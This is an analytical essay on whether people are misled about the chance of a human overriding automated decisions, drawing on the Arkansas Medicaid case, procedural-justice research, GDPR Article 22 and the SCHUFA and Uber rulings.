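# Apparent human involvement in automated decisions: are people misled about the chance of an override?

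## The claim, and what would show it to be true

Banks, benefits agencies, insurers and courts use computer systems to sort or score many of the people they deal with. There is often still a person somewhere in the process, such as an assessor who types in the answers, an adviser across a desk, or an official whose name is on the letter. *Apparent human involvement* is anything that leads the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, to think that somebody decides, reviews or can intervene. Sometimes that impression is correct. When it is wrong, the decision subject may hope that a member of staff will change the automated result in their case, which is called an *override*, even though no member of staff can do so.

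Dobbs, an Arkansas woman who depended on a state programme for help at home, met such a person when an assessor came to work out how much help she needed. The Verge's article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) describes the visit. The assessor typed notes into a computer and then told Dobbs that her help would fall to 32 hours a week. Dobbs pleaded with her and explained that this was not enough. Her condition had not improved since the previous assessment, but an algorithm now computed the hours from the assessor's entries. By Dobbs's account, neither woman quite understood what was happening.

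The state's Department of Human Services switched on 1 January 2016 from a method based on nurses' discretion to one based on computer algorithms, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). The Verge's article reports that before the switch, assessors had wide leeway to assign whatever hours they thought necessary. A recipient who remembered those years had good reason to think that pleading might work. The state also could not simply return to the old method. When Legal Aid proposed going back to nurses' discretion, a federal Medicaid official replied that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

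Dobbs plainly lost something when the state cut her hours. It is harder to say whether she lost anything more because the person who told her seemed able to help.

### Appearance and fact

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) introduced the terms for this problem in *Strange Loops*. They asked whether it matters that a human *appears* to be involved in an automated decision, apart from whether one is. Other scholars had mostly asked whether human involvement makes these decisions more accurate, or whether it serves values such as dignity and legitimacy.

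Their definition of a *human in the loop* covers systems in which a machine first sorts cases and a human agent then has some meaningful influence, "up to and including override", over individual cases. The influence may be procedural, such as moving a file up the queue or deciding which files deserve more of the agency's resources. It may also affect the outcome or the agency's stated reasons for it. Programmers and product designers do not count, however much they shape the system, because they exercise no discretion over individual cases.

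Crossing the fact of involvement with its appearance yields four kinds of system:

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor who uses a scan to reach a diagnosis | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot that passes for a person, or a clerk with no discretion |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a delivery robot that distant workers steer | Full automation: a lottery |

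Designers call a feature *skeuomorphic* when it keeps the look or sound of an older device after its function has gone, as with the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the feature is a human who still appears to be involved in a decision but no longer has a function in it.

The paper's most useful example involves no advanced technology. Someone goes to a motor-vehicle office to register a car with a digital insurance card, but the rules require a paper one. Because a human clerk delivers the refusal, the applicant may think that a good or sufficiently emotional argument could change the result. But the clerk has no authority to depart from the rules and can only say so.

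Brennan-Marquez and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a mistaken sense of human involvement can lead people to believe there are more opportunities to intervene and override than there are. They cite no study for that claim and present no survey, experiment or count of their own. They argue from examples, some of them familiar. That is a fair way to open a subject, and they say they mean to raise questions rather than resolve them. They also do not treat the appearance of a human as always bad. A patient may reasonably want a person to deliver a grave prognosis even if a machine arrived at it, and an elderly person may be better off with a care robot that feels human.

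One step in their argument combines two separate complaints. They write that people who face such systems have "no real opportunity for appeal", an *appeal* being a request that somebody look again at a decision already made, and that the human acts as a "bait-and-switch". The missing appeal follows from how the office designed its process, and a ticket machine with the same rules would also refuse the applicant. Only the bait-and-switch concerns what the applicant expected. Their footnote on Connecticut gives an example of the process changing while the human involvement stays the same. The state relaxed its paperwork and began to accept digital insurance cards, which they say made the system more forgiving without making it any more human. An applicant with the card on a phone can now register the car, although the clerk's role has not changed.

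### Rubber stamps, gates and switches

The four-way table reduces matters of degree to a yes or a no. According to a note to the table, humans can have more or less discretion, and people may see correctly that a human is present but misjudge what that human can do. The note fits the Arkansas assessor better than the table does, because Dobbs was right that a human was present and, if she was wrong about anything, it was the assessor's authority.

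Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes the same human role in a discussion of legal responsibility. He calls a system *quasi-automated* when a human only rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automated process. In one of his cases, a border officer receives a list of passengers to search, compiled by an algorithm from airline records and social media. The officer can in theory ignore the list, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely, partly because of conversations with people who know the system. He also cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. Another case is Facebook's outsourced moderators, who had a few seconds for each image. Wagner suspects that the company kept them partly to suggest that humans were in charge.

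He proposes seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from real involvement:

1. Time. The less of it the person has for the task, the likelier quasi-automation is.
2. Qualification. A person without the relevant training is likelier to be a rubber stamp.
3. Liability. Heavy legal blame for failures suggests that the organisation put the person there to take it.
4. Support. Psychological and other help with demanding work counts as a sign of real involvement.
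5. Adaptation. It is a bad sign if the person must fit the system instead of the system serving the person.
6. Information. The person needs access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency. The person needs the authority to change the decision, and should use it regularly.

The wording about authority comes from European data-protection regulators, who do not count a token gesture as human involvement. Wagner sets no thresholds, such as a minimum review time. Time, information and authority directly affect an applicant's chance of a different answer. Liability and support are better evidence of how an organisation treats its workers than of that chance. *Nominal review* is review by somebody who lacks the authority, information, time or incentive to change the result.

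Wagner's term "quasi-automation" describes what the human does, whereas "skeuomorphic humanity" also depends on what outsiders see. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat the first as another name for the second, but the two only partly overlap. For example, a back-office reviewer who rubber-stamps every file fits Wagner's term but doesn't mislead applicants who have never heard of the reviewer.

The word "loop" can also mislead. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop by cause and effect. She is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and she can stop or alter it. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine, so a clerk who approves everything counts as in the loop, although Baum and Laux stress that this does not mean she provides oversight. Under the 2019 definition,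 the same clerk is out of the loop because she has no meaningful influence. A company's claim that a human takes part in every decision could therefore be literally true, yet lead a customer to infer wrongly that a human considers each one.

### Absent, powerless, or seldom moved

The decision subject's false belief depends on the position of the human who appears to be involved. If there is no human, as when a chatbot passes for an employee, the subject falsely believes that there is one.

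If the person involved has no power to change the decision, a decision subject who believes an override is possible is right that someone is there but wrong about what that person can do. A person without that power may still do useful work. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that people play in automated processes. The corrective role includes fixing the system's errors and adjusting its output to the situation, while the interface role involves helping people deal with the system. The Arkansas assessor served as an interface but had no corrective role. She could not intervene under the definition in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), which requires the competence and authority to change the output.

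The hardest case is an official who can override results but seldom does. The decision subject is then right that an override is possible but may be badly wrong about the odds. The natural measure is the *override rate*, the share of automated results that staff change. A low rate can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but it can equally come from a system that is usually right. Wagner regards rare disagreement with the machine as a strong sign that the human's agency is insufficient. But Baum and Laux argue that someone who watches carefully and chooses not to act still protects people, because she would have stopped a defective result if one had appeared. The overall rate also doesn't show who benefits, since staff might change very few results overall and still change most of those in which the applicant's circumstances do not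 fit the form.

German consumer lending seems to work somewhat like that. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked at lending institutions. The banks' systems give front-desk staff a green, red or yellow light. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system's recommendation. Staff can also depart from a recommendation or bypass the system. One banker recalled an employee processing a home loan entirely by hand for parents on parental leave. Another adviser described a man whose severance payment would last until his pension began ten months later, but whom a rating system would record only as having no income. Discretion can also hurt applicants. The same adviser spoke of colleagues who turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in that line of business.

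An applicant at one of these banks who believes that a person can step in is correct. The interviews establish that staff have a mandate to do so but not how often they use it, so the likelihood of intervention remains unknown. Bank employees also have an interest in describing their own judgement as important.

### Four links

For apparent human involvement to harm people by misleading them, four things must hold:

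1. Decision subjects believe that a human can intervene in their case.
2. The belief is false, or it exaggerates the chance.
3. The belief changes what they do, for instance whether they appeal, when, or to whom.
4. They end up worse off because of it.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers have to ask people what they believe, because conduct is a poor guide to belief. Dobbs may have pleaded because she thought the assessor could relent, or simply because she was desperate. Checking whether the belief is accurate requires staff rules, override rates and the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are changed in the appellant's favour. The overturn rate covers only people who appealed, so it can be misleading when applied to those who did not. To show that a belief alters behaviour, researchers have to compare people who hold it with similar people who do not.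 The final link requires evidence of an actual loss, such as a missed deadline or an unnecessary payment.

Evidence for one link does not establish the others. A file showing that officials approved a thousand results without reading them would establish that review was nominal, but not that any of the thousand people expected a more thorough review. This is easy to overlook because work on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system and not on the person whom the decision affects, as Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*.

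### The truthful-description test

Even when all the facts are known, it can be hard to tell whether a false belief or a bad decision caused the harm, because the two often occur together. One way to separate them is to imagine the same process, truthfully described. The data, the rules, the powers of the staff and the routes of appeal stay the same. The only change is what the decision subject learns about who decides and who can alter the result. If she would have ended up better off, the false belief caused at least part of the harm. If not, the harm came from the decision or from a missing remedy, however misleading the appearance of human involvement may have been.

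Suppose the assessor had told Dobbs at the door that an algorithm would set her hours and that nobody in the room could change them. She might have skipped trying to persuade the assessor and looked for a lawyer sooner, which would have had some value, but her hours would still have been cut to 32 a week.

The court case complicates this a little. Federal judge D. Price Marshall ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change in how it determined hours, and Legal Aid of Arkansas said more than 7,000 elderly and disabled people stood to benefit. A fuller description might therefore have helped recipients contest the cuts. But inadequate notice is a different problem from a false belief about the assessor, because a recipient who knew the assessor was powerless could still have had no idea how the state calculated her hours.

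An invented case shows what a positive result would look like. A borrower has thirty days to dispute a record in writing. She spends them phoning a sympathetic agent who has no power to change anything, and she misses the deadline. If she had known on the first day that the agent couldn't help, she would have sent a written dispute, and she would have won if her complaint was sound. This kind of harm requires that a written dispute could have worked. Where there is no working remedy, or the only appeal is an *automated re-check* that runs the same data through the same rules, knowing the truth can spare people time and false hope but cannot get them a better decision.

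A true statement can also leave people worse off. If the German parents had heard only that staff rarely depart from the system, they might never have asked for the loan that an employee arranged by hand. An accurate account has to include the exceptions too.

The test does not address some objections to apparent human involvement. A person may be right to resent a deception even if it left her no worse off. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also worry that a familiar human face might lull the public into accepting automation it would otherwise reject. Comparing one applicant's outcomes could not detect that harm to collective choice.

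## How a mistaken belief could change what people do

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues conflate two reactions to a clerk without discretion. The clerk's presence first reassures applicants, because they expect someone with power to hear them out. Then they discover that arguing is useless. These reactions could lead to different behavior. A reassured applicant may let the matter drop, a hopeful one may go on pleading, and an angry one may hire a lawyer or give up.

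Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s under the name *procedural justice*, meaning the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its result. Most of their work concerns courts, police and employers. Their theories differ on what people want from a hearing, and therefore on what happens when the hearing cannot change the decision.

### Voice as a means of control

*Voice* is the chance to put one's case to a decision-maker, whether or not it changes the result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who founded the field, thought that people value voice for the control it gives them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the research that followed and explains their distinction between decision control and process control. *Decision control* is the parties' power to shape the outcome directly, and *process control*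 is their influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. People who bargain have both. In an idealised adversarial trial, they give up decision control but keep process control because they present their own case. They have neither before an inquisitor who both investigates and rules.

Thibaut and Walker described procedures of this sort to American students, without using words like "lawyer" and "judge", and asked them to compare the procedures for imaginary disputes. A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people who cannot make the decision themselves at least want to influence it, since that improves their chance of a good result.

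If that is right, talking to a clerk is useful only as far as the clerk can act on what the applicant says. We would expect an applicant to argue her case energetically if she thinks the clerk can override the computer, and to lose interest once she learns otherwise. This is probably most true while the outcome is still undecided. MacCoun cites work by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people chose between procedures beforehand based on which they thought would get them the best outcome, but afterwards judged the procedure by how they had been treated.

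Whether people speak up may also depend on who seems to be listening. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found in two laboratory studies that people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority receiving the grievance.

MacCoun thinks the effects Thibaut and Walker discovered have held up better than their explanation of them. Recent work on automated hiring gives some reason to agree. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) found that job seekers did not value an appeal more when wrongful rejections were more common.

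### Speaking after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the control explanation directly in 1990. By MacCoun's account, students took part in a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload, and chance determined which of three treatments each student got:

- One group had no opportunity to comment.
- Another group heard a demanding schedule described as tentative. The experimenter asked for their views and then announced a schedule closer to what they wanted.
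- The remaining group heard that the schedule was final and would not change, but that the experimenter would welcome their comments. He listened, then calmly repeated his decision.

Students who commented after the decision was final rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no say, though less fair than those who spoke before the decision. If people wanted voice only for the sake of control, commenting afterwards should have made no difference. The students who did so also felt they had more control than the silent group, even though the experimenter had just told them they had none.

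The gap between the two groups that spoke is hard to interpret because the students who spoke early also saw the experimenter give way. Comparing the students who spoke late with the silent group is more useful here, since neither group could affect the workload. This comparison suggests that being listened to can itself create a mistaken sense of influence. Lind and colleagues suspected that the effect on perceived fairness would be even more likely when a decision-maker hides that comments are useless, but they did not test this in the experiment. They measured ratings from students in a simulated job, and the students had no formal appeal to use or neglect.

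Tyler and Lind's explanation is that people infer from procedures where they stand with a group and its authorities. People therefore look for neutrality, good faith and signs of respect, and a hearing can provide these without changing the result. In *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), researchers promised participants one of three levels of influence over the evaluation of a written assignment. The more participants appreciated having a say, the more just they tended to find the process. This correlation fits Tyler and Lind's explanation but cannot establish it.

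On this theory, an attentive official with no power to change the decision can still give people something they want. The effect should be strongest when people care about their relationship with the authority. MacCoun reports stronger effects among people who identify with the group concerned, and weaker effects among members of minorities who identify strongly with their own group but weakly with the wider society. A claimant who deals with the same benefits office every year probably cares more about what its staff think of them than a customer who rings a call centre once.

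People will also go to some trouble to be heard. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced compulsory arbitration hearings for motor-accident claims worth up to $15,000, though the parties could reject the result. The state hoped to relieve its courts, but private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, as many disputes that the parties would otherwise have settled went to a hearing. In surveys, plaintiffs and defendants both rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving costs. The hearings did offer them a verdict as well as a chance to speak, but the episode makes it hard to assume that everybody who contests a decision is weighing their chance of success.

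### Reassurance and anger

MacCoun worries that an authority could use listening and courtesy, which are easy to offer, to distract people from unfair results. He borrows a comparison from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1952 about how swindlers "cool the mark out" by having somebody console the victim until he accepts the loss and goes home quietly. Goffman saw the same thing at the complaints desks of shops.

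MacCoun also tells of a colleague who watched lawyers agree on a settlement. One of the lawyers complained that his client might refuse it because she wanted a hearing, so the judge put on a robe and staged one in an otherwise empty courtroom. The client gave her account from the witness chair and then accepted the settlement. The judge used the hearing to secure her consent rather than to inform a decision. The settlement may still have been a good one, so the story does not show that she lost by accepting it. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

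Some evidence suggests that perceived fairness affects whether people contest decisions. Lind and colleagues studied civil litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitration award or reject it and go to trial. Acceptance was more closely associated with how fair the litigants thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). In another study of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, whether they sued was more strongly related to how they felt the employer had treated them at the dismissal than to the money they could expect to win. Interviews four months later suggested that the ratings were more likely a cause of the lawsuits than a consequence. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would save employers $13,200 per dismissal.

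These results come closest to measuring an actual decision to appeal, and they point towards reassurance. But they are correlations, and hearings that seemed fair may often have been fair, so litigants who accepted an award afterwards were not necessarily misled. Attitudes can also be poor predictors of behaviour. In a survey of Californians that MacCoun describes, trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted acceptance of their decisions fairly well, with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, but barely predicted a direct measure of compliance, at 0.12 and 0.06.

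The people with most reason to appeal may be the easiest to reassure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 samples and found that the fairness of the procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. A fair procedure can also lead people to blame themselves. According to Brockner, Heuer and colleagues, in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, people use the fairness of a procedure to judge how responsible they are for their results. A borrower who believes that a careful officer studied her application may therefore conclude that the refusal reflects on her, and see nothing to contest. The effect on her willingness to contest is an inference from their findings, which concern self-evaluation rather than appeals.

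Reassurance should work best on people who cannot check the decision for themselves. Lind and van den Bos argue that when people lack information about an outcome, they rely on the fairness of the procedure instead. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to participants who knew what others had received, or who already knew whether they could trust the authority. Skitka and Houston found that when people had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought his conviction unfair however well the trial had gone. Dobbs, the Arkansas woman whose care hours the state cut, knew that her condition had not improved, so a kind assessor was unlikely to persuade her that she needed less help.

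The psychologist Robert Folger named the opposite reaction the *frustration effect*. People who speak up and still get a bad result can become more resentful than people who never had a say. Workplace researchers call it *pseudo-voice* when a manager invites opinions she does not intend to consider. In their view, employees who realise this resent the invitation and stop offering opinions. Folger's broader theory, as MacCoun summarises it, is that people are most discontented when the result has little justification and they can easily imagine a better one. A claimant who learns that a neighbour in the same condition kept her hours can easily imagine a better result.

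The students who commented on a final decision did not react this way on average. The experimenter had told them the truth, so he had not raised their hopes. A clerk who nods and takes notes may raise a claimant's hopes. Lind and colleagues' suspicion and Folger's frustration effect are compatible if the suspicion describes people who have not found out that their words were useless and the frustration effect describes people who have. The timing of that discovery then matters a good deal, because a claimant who becomes angry before the appeal deadline may appeal, whereas one who finds out a year later no longer can. Anger does not always lead to action either, since someone who feels cheated by one procedure may expect nothing better from the next.

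### When an appeal is worth making

A little arithmetic helps to show when a mistaken belief costs anything. Let *p* be the chance of success that a person believes she has, *V* the value of winning, and *c* the cost of appealing in money, time and worry, which she bears whether she wins or loses. If she cares about nothing else, she appeals when

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Her true chance is *q*, so the appeal is worth *q* × *V* − *c* to her on average, whatever she believes.

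Suppose that *V* is 1,000 and *c* is 100. These figures and all those that follow are invented. A woman who expects a sympathetic official to read her letter puts her chance of success at 0.4. She expects the appeal to bring in 400 on average, which is more than it costs, so she goes ahead. But the office only runs an automated re-check of the same data, and her true chance is 0.02. The appeal therefore brings in 20 on average, and her expected loss is 80.

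A second woman puts her chance of a reversal at 0.05. She expects an appeal to gain her 50 and cost her 100, so she doesn't appeal. But the office would reverse the decision in eight out of ten cases like hers. An appeal would have gained her 800 on average, so she gives up an expected 700 after the cost.

With these stakes, an appeal is worth making if the chance of success is above 0.1. A mistaken belief changes the decision only when the believed chance and the true chance are on opposite sides of 0.1. Someone who believes her chance is 0.9 when it is 0.2 is further from the truth than the first woman, but she loses nothing, because the appeal is still worth 100 to her. A survey could therefore find that people badly misjudge the powers of staff without showing any effect on appeals.

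The possible losses are also unequal. The first woman, who overestimates her chances, can lose at most the 100 she spends on appealing, while the second, who underestimates hers, can lose up to 900 if an appeal was certain to succeed.

Apparent human involvement can make people overestimate or underestimate their chance of winning an appeal. If a human seems to be handling the appeal, they may expect a fresh hearing and be too hopeful. If a human seems to have made the original decision, they may assume that this person considered everything and that appealing is pointless, or they may think that a human, unlike a machine, can be persuaded. We cannot tell from the theory which of these thoughts prevails. A low rate of appeals, such as American health insurers see, could come from misplaced respect for an earlier review, ignorance of the right to appeal, or a correct guess that the case is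 weak.

The value of being heard complicates the first example. If telling her story is worth 90 to the woman with the hopeless appeal, her expected loss of 80 becomes a gain of 10. Evidence from the New Jersey litigants suggests that this value can be large. But nobody hears her story in an automated re-check, so she benefits only while she believes that somebody heard it. If Folger is right, she may feel worse afterwards than if she had never written.

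### Missed deadlines and other remedies

False hope does more harm when it leads someone to pursue a useless appeal instead of a useful one. Suppose the first woman could instead have complained to an independent reviewer, at a cost of 200 and with an even chance of winning 1,000, for an expected gain of 300. If the deadline for that complaint passes while she waits for the result of the automated re-check, she has an expected loss of 80 instead, so the mistake costs her 380. If she still has time to complain afterwards, she loses only the original 80 and some time. The harm therefore depends heavily on the rules about deadlines, particularly whether an internal appeal pauses the deadlines for other remedies.

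Some rules make a nearly hopeless appeal worth filing. For example, she might have to lose the internal appeal before she can go to the independent reviewer, who charges her 100 and again gives her an even chance. The internal appeal still costs 100 and succeeds two times in a hundred. In the other 98 cases she gains access to a remedy worth 400, so the whole route is worth 312. It would be accurate to tell her that the internal appeal almost never succeeds, but if nobody mentioned the next stage, she might not file and would lose the 312.

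A mistaken belief can also affect what people put in an appeal. An applicant who imagines a sympathetic reader may write about hardship when the office needs a payslip that corrects the income on its file. She could overestimate how much a plea would help and underestimate how much a document would. The motorist with a digital insurance card was in roughly this position, since arguing with the clerk could not have helped but going home to print the card probably would have.

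### What happens when people learn the truth

Whether an honest notice about the chance of success would solve the problem depends on which chance it gives. Take 1,000 people whom a system has refused, with the same stakes as before. For 50 of them, the system used a wrong record that staff would correct on request, and their chance of succeeding on appeal is 0.8. The other 950 have no such error, and their chance is 0.02. If all 1,000 appealed, the expected number of successes would be 59, or about 6%.

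| What the 1,000 people believe | Who appeals | Result for the 950 | Result for the 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person will listen, and the chance is 40% | Everyone | −76,000 | +35,000 | −41,000 |
| The chance is the true average, about 6% | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each knows her own chance | The 50 | 0 | +35,000 | +35,000 |

At first, everyone expects a sympathetic reader and appeals. Then a notice tells them the true average chance of success is 6%, and they all stop appealing because an appeal is only worthwhile if the chance is at least 10%. As a group, they are 41,000 better off. But all of the gain goes to people whose appeals would almost certainly have failed. The 50 people whom the system refused by mistake lose an expected 700 each, because their false belief had helped them by getting them to appeal.

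The notice would do better to describe the errors that staff can correct and the evidence they need. Someone with a wrong income on her file could then tell that it applied to her, but only if she could see the record that the system used. Without that record, the 50 cannot tell themselves apart from the 950, and the average is the best estimate any of them can make.

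## What laws and notices promise about human intervention

Data-protection law partly determines whether someone with a wrong income on her file can find the mistake. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them, and some can insist that a human look at a decision a computer has made about them. Few of them will have read the regulation, so they are more likely to learn of the right to human review from a company's privacy notice or a regulator's website, if they learn of it at all. These texts show what people are told to expect, though not what they believe.

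### Article 22

The right to a human comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the article applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's reliability or finances.
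3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects her to a similar degree.

The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may not make such decisions unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or made with her explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide for the same three things. The organisation must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

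This amounts to a promise that people can be heard and can appeal, with no promise about the result. The phrase "human intervention" could easily suggest one, because someone who hears that she can have a person intervene may picture that person changing the decision. However, an organisation can meet the duty with a careful review that leaves the decision as it was.

Regulators lose some precision when they summarise these rules for the public. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission describes processing as automated when it is "carried out without human intervention", and says the safeguards "may include" a right to obtain such intervention. A customer whose bank has told her that an underwriter checks every application could reasonably conclude from the first phrase that the right does not apply to her, but she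 would be correct only if the underwriter's check was a real one.

### How a reviewer can remove the right

The legal effect of human review in an automated process depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK by LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, makes this distinction. Review before the decision helps determine whether the decision is "solely automated". Data-protection law may oblige the organisation to provide review afterwards.

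The first role creates an awkward incentive to add token human involvement. Imagine two lenders that use the same scoring system and refuse the same applicant. One lender's computer sends the refusal directly, so the lender must offer her human intervention, hear her side and let her contest the result. The other lender shows the refusal to an employee, who glances at the screen and presses a key. If that keypress counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply and the second lender owes her none of those things under it, even though the employee only appeared to review her case.

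European regulators anticipated this in guidance that their joint body, then called the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) summarises the guidance as requiring human involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The 2017 version already contained the phrase "token gesture", which Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* repeats. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, an organisation could not escape the article by having employees rubber-stamp machine-generated profiles.

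The standard for review after a decision is similar. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has told organisations that the safeguards cannot be token gestures, and has quoted European guidance that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data. An automated re-check would fail that standard because no person assesses the data.

Under the rules as written, then, the second lender's keypress does not count as meaningful human involvement. But authority and competence depend on an employee's post and training, and a lender could document both even for someone who handles a file every few seconds. The applicant cannot see how long the employee spent on her file. She would have to suspect that the review was nominal before she thought of claiming a right that applies only if it was.

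### When a score is already the decision

OQ, the woman whose case reached the Court of Justice, had trouble even finding out who had decided to refuse her a loan. The lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information to its business partners and that they made the decisions.

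On that view, OQ could not get an explanation of the score from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied deciding anything, and a lender that did decide would generally not know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection. The Court of Justice agreed and closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision where it plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. In those cases, SCHUFA's scoring falls under Article 22, which prohibits it unless an exception applies.

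The score was decisive because, according to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". This means, roughly, that the override rate for low scores was near zero. The Court of Justice accepted the finding without counting refusals, and it did not say how often a bank would have to lend despite a bad score before the score stopped being decisive. Whether the banks were right to follow the scores did not matter either, since a score that banks follow because it is accurate still determines who gets a loan.

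The German bankers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed described a looser arrangement, in which analysts could depart from the system's recommendation. If a bank's analysts often do so, a poor score might not play a determining role, and the scoring might fall outside Article 22. Applicants would then have a weaker legal right to human intervention, even though they would be more likely to reach someone who could help.

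The ruling also means that an applicant who tries to persuade an employee at the bank may be appealing to the wrong company. The right in the judgment is to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the processing, and for the score that organisation is SCHUFA.

### Uber's reviewers

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers claimed that it had done so by automated means alone. Uber argued that its own staff had made the decision, whereas SCHUFA had argued that somebody else made the decision in its case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said that the two had to agree and that internal protocols required them to examine other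 facts as well.

In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's description of its specialised team to conclude that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*. This test was easy for Uber to pass, because any large firm can produce a written procedure that gives employees authority.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. English accounts agree that it used the phrase "purely symbolic act" but differ slightly on what it found. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found the reviews were not much more than such an act. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports only that Uber had not shown they were more than that. This narrower version means that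 Uber lost because it failed to prove real human involvement, and it leaves open what the reviewers in Kraków did.

BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator mentions a lack of examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to, after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding on permanent deactivation.

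The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, he did not dispute this, and the court thought the interview made actual human intervention plausible enough. An interview is decent evidence that a person looked at the case, but weaker evidence that she might have changed her mind. A company that wanted to stay outside Article 22 could hold interviews when its decision was already final, much as in Lind and colleagues' workload experiment.

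The appeal court also rejected the interviewed driver's request for information about Uber's system, because it read the right to that information as covering only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading, arguing that the regulation's wording is unclear in several languages and that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Austria's data-protection authority read the right more broadly in 2020 and granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, if a human genuinely reviews the decision, the driver has neither the right to contest it nor the right to learn how the software assessed him.

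The other three drivers did not get their information quickly after they won. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by ADCU, the union that supported the case, reports that a Dutch court ruled in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment.

The Dutch data-protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with it on the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m*. The same dispute about whether a human was involved has thus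 come before both judges and a regulator.

The rulings are good evidence that human review at Uber was nominal, or at least that Uber could not prove it was meaningful, but they do not show that drivers had been counting on a human to intervene. Uber stated in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users for fraud, and it told the four drivers that their deactivations were final. The drivers argued in court that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their cases, and Uber cited its reviewers in its defence.

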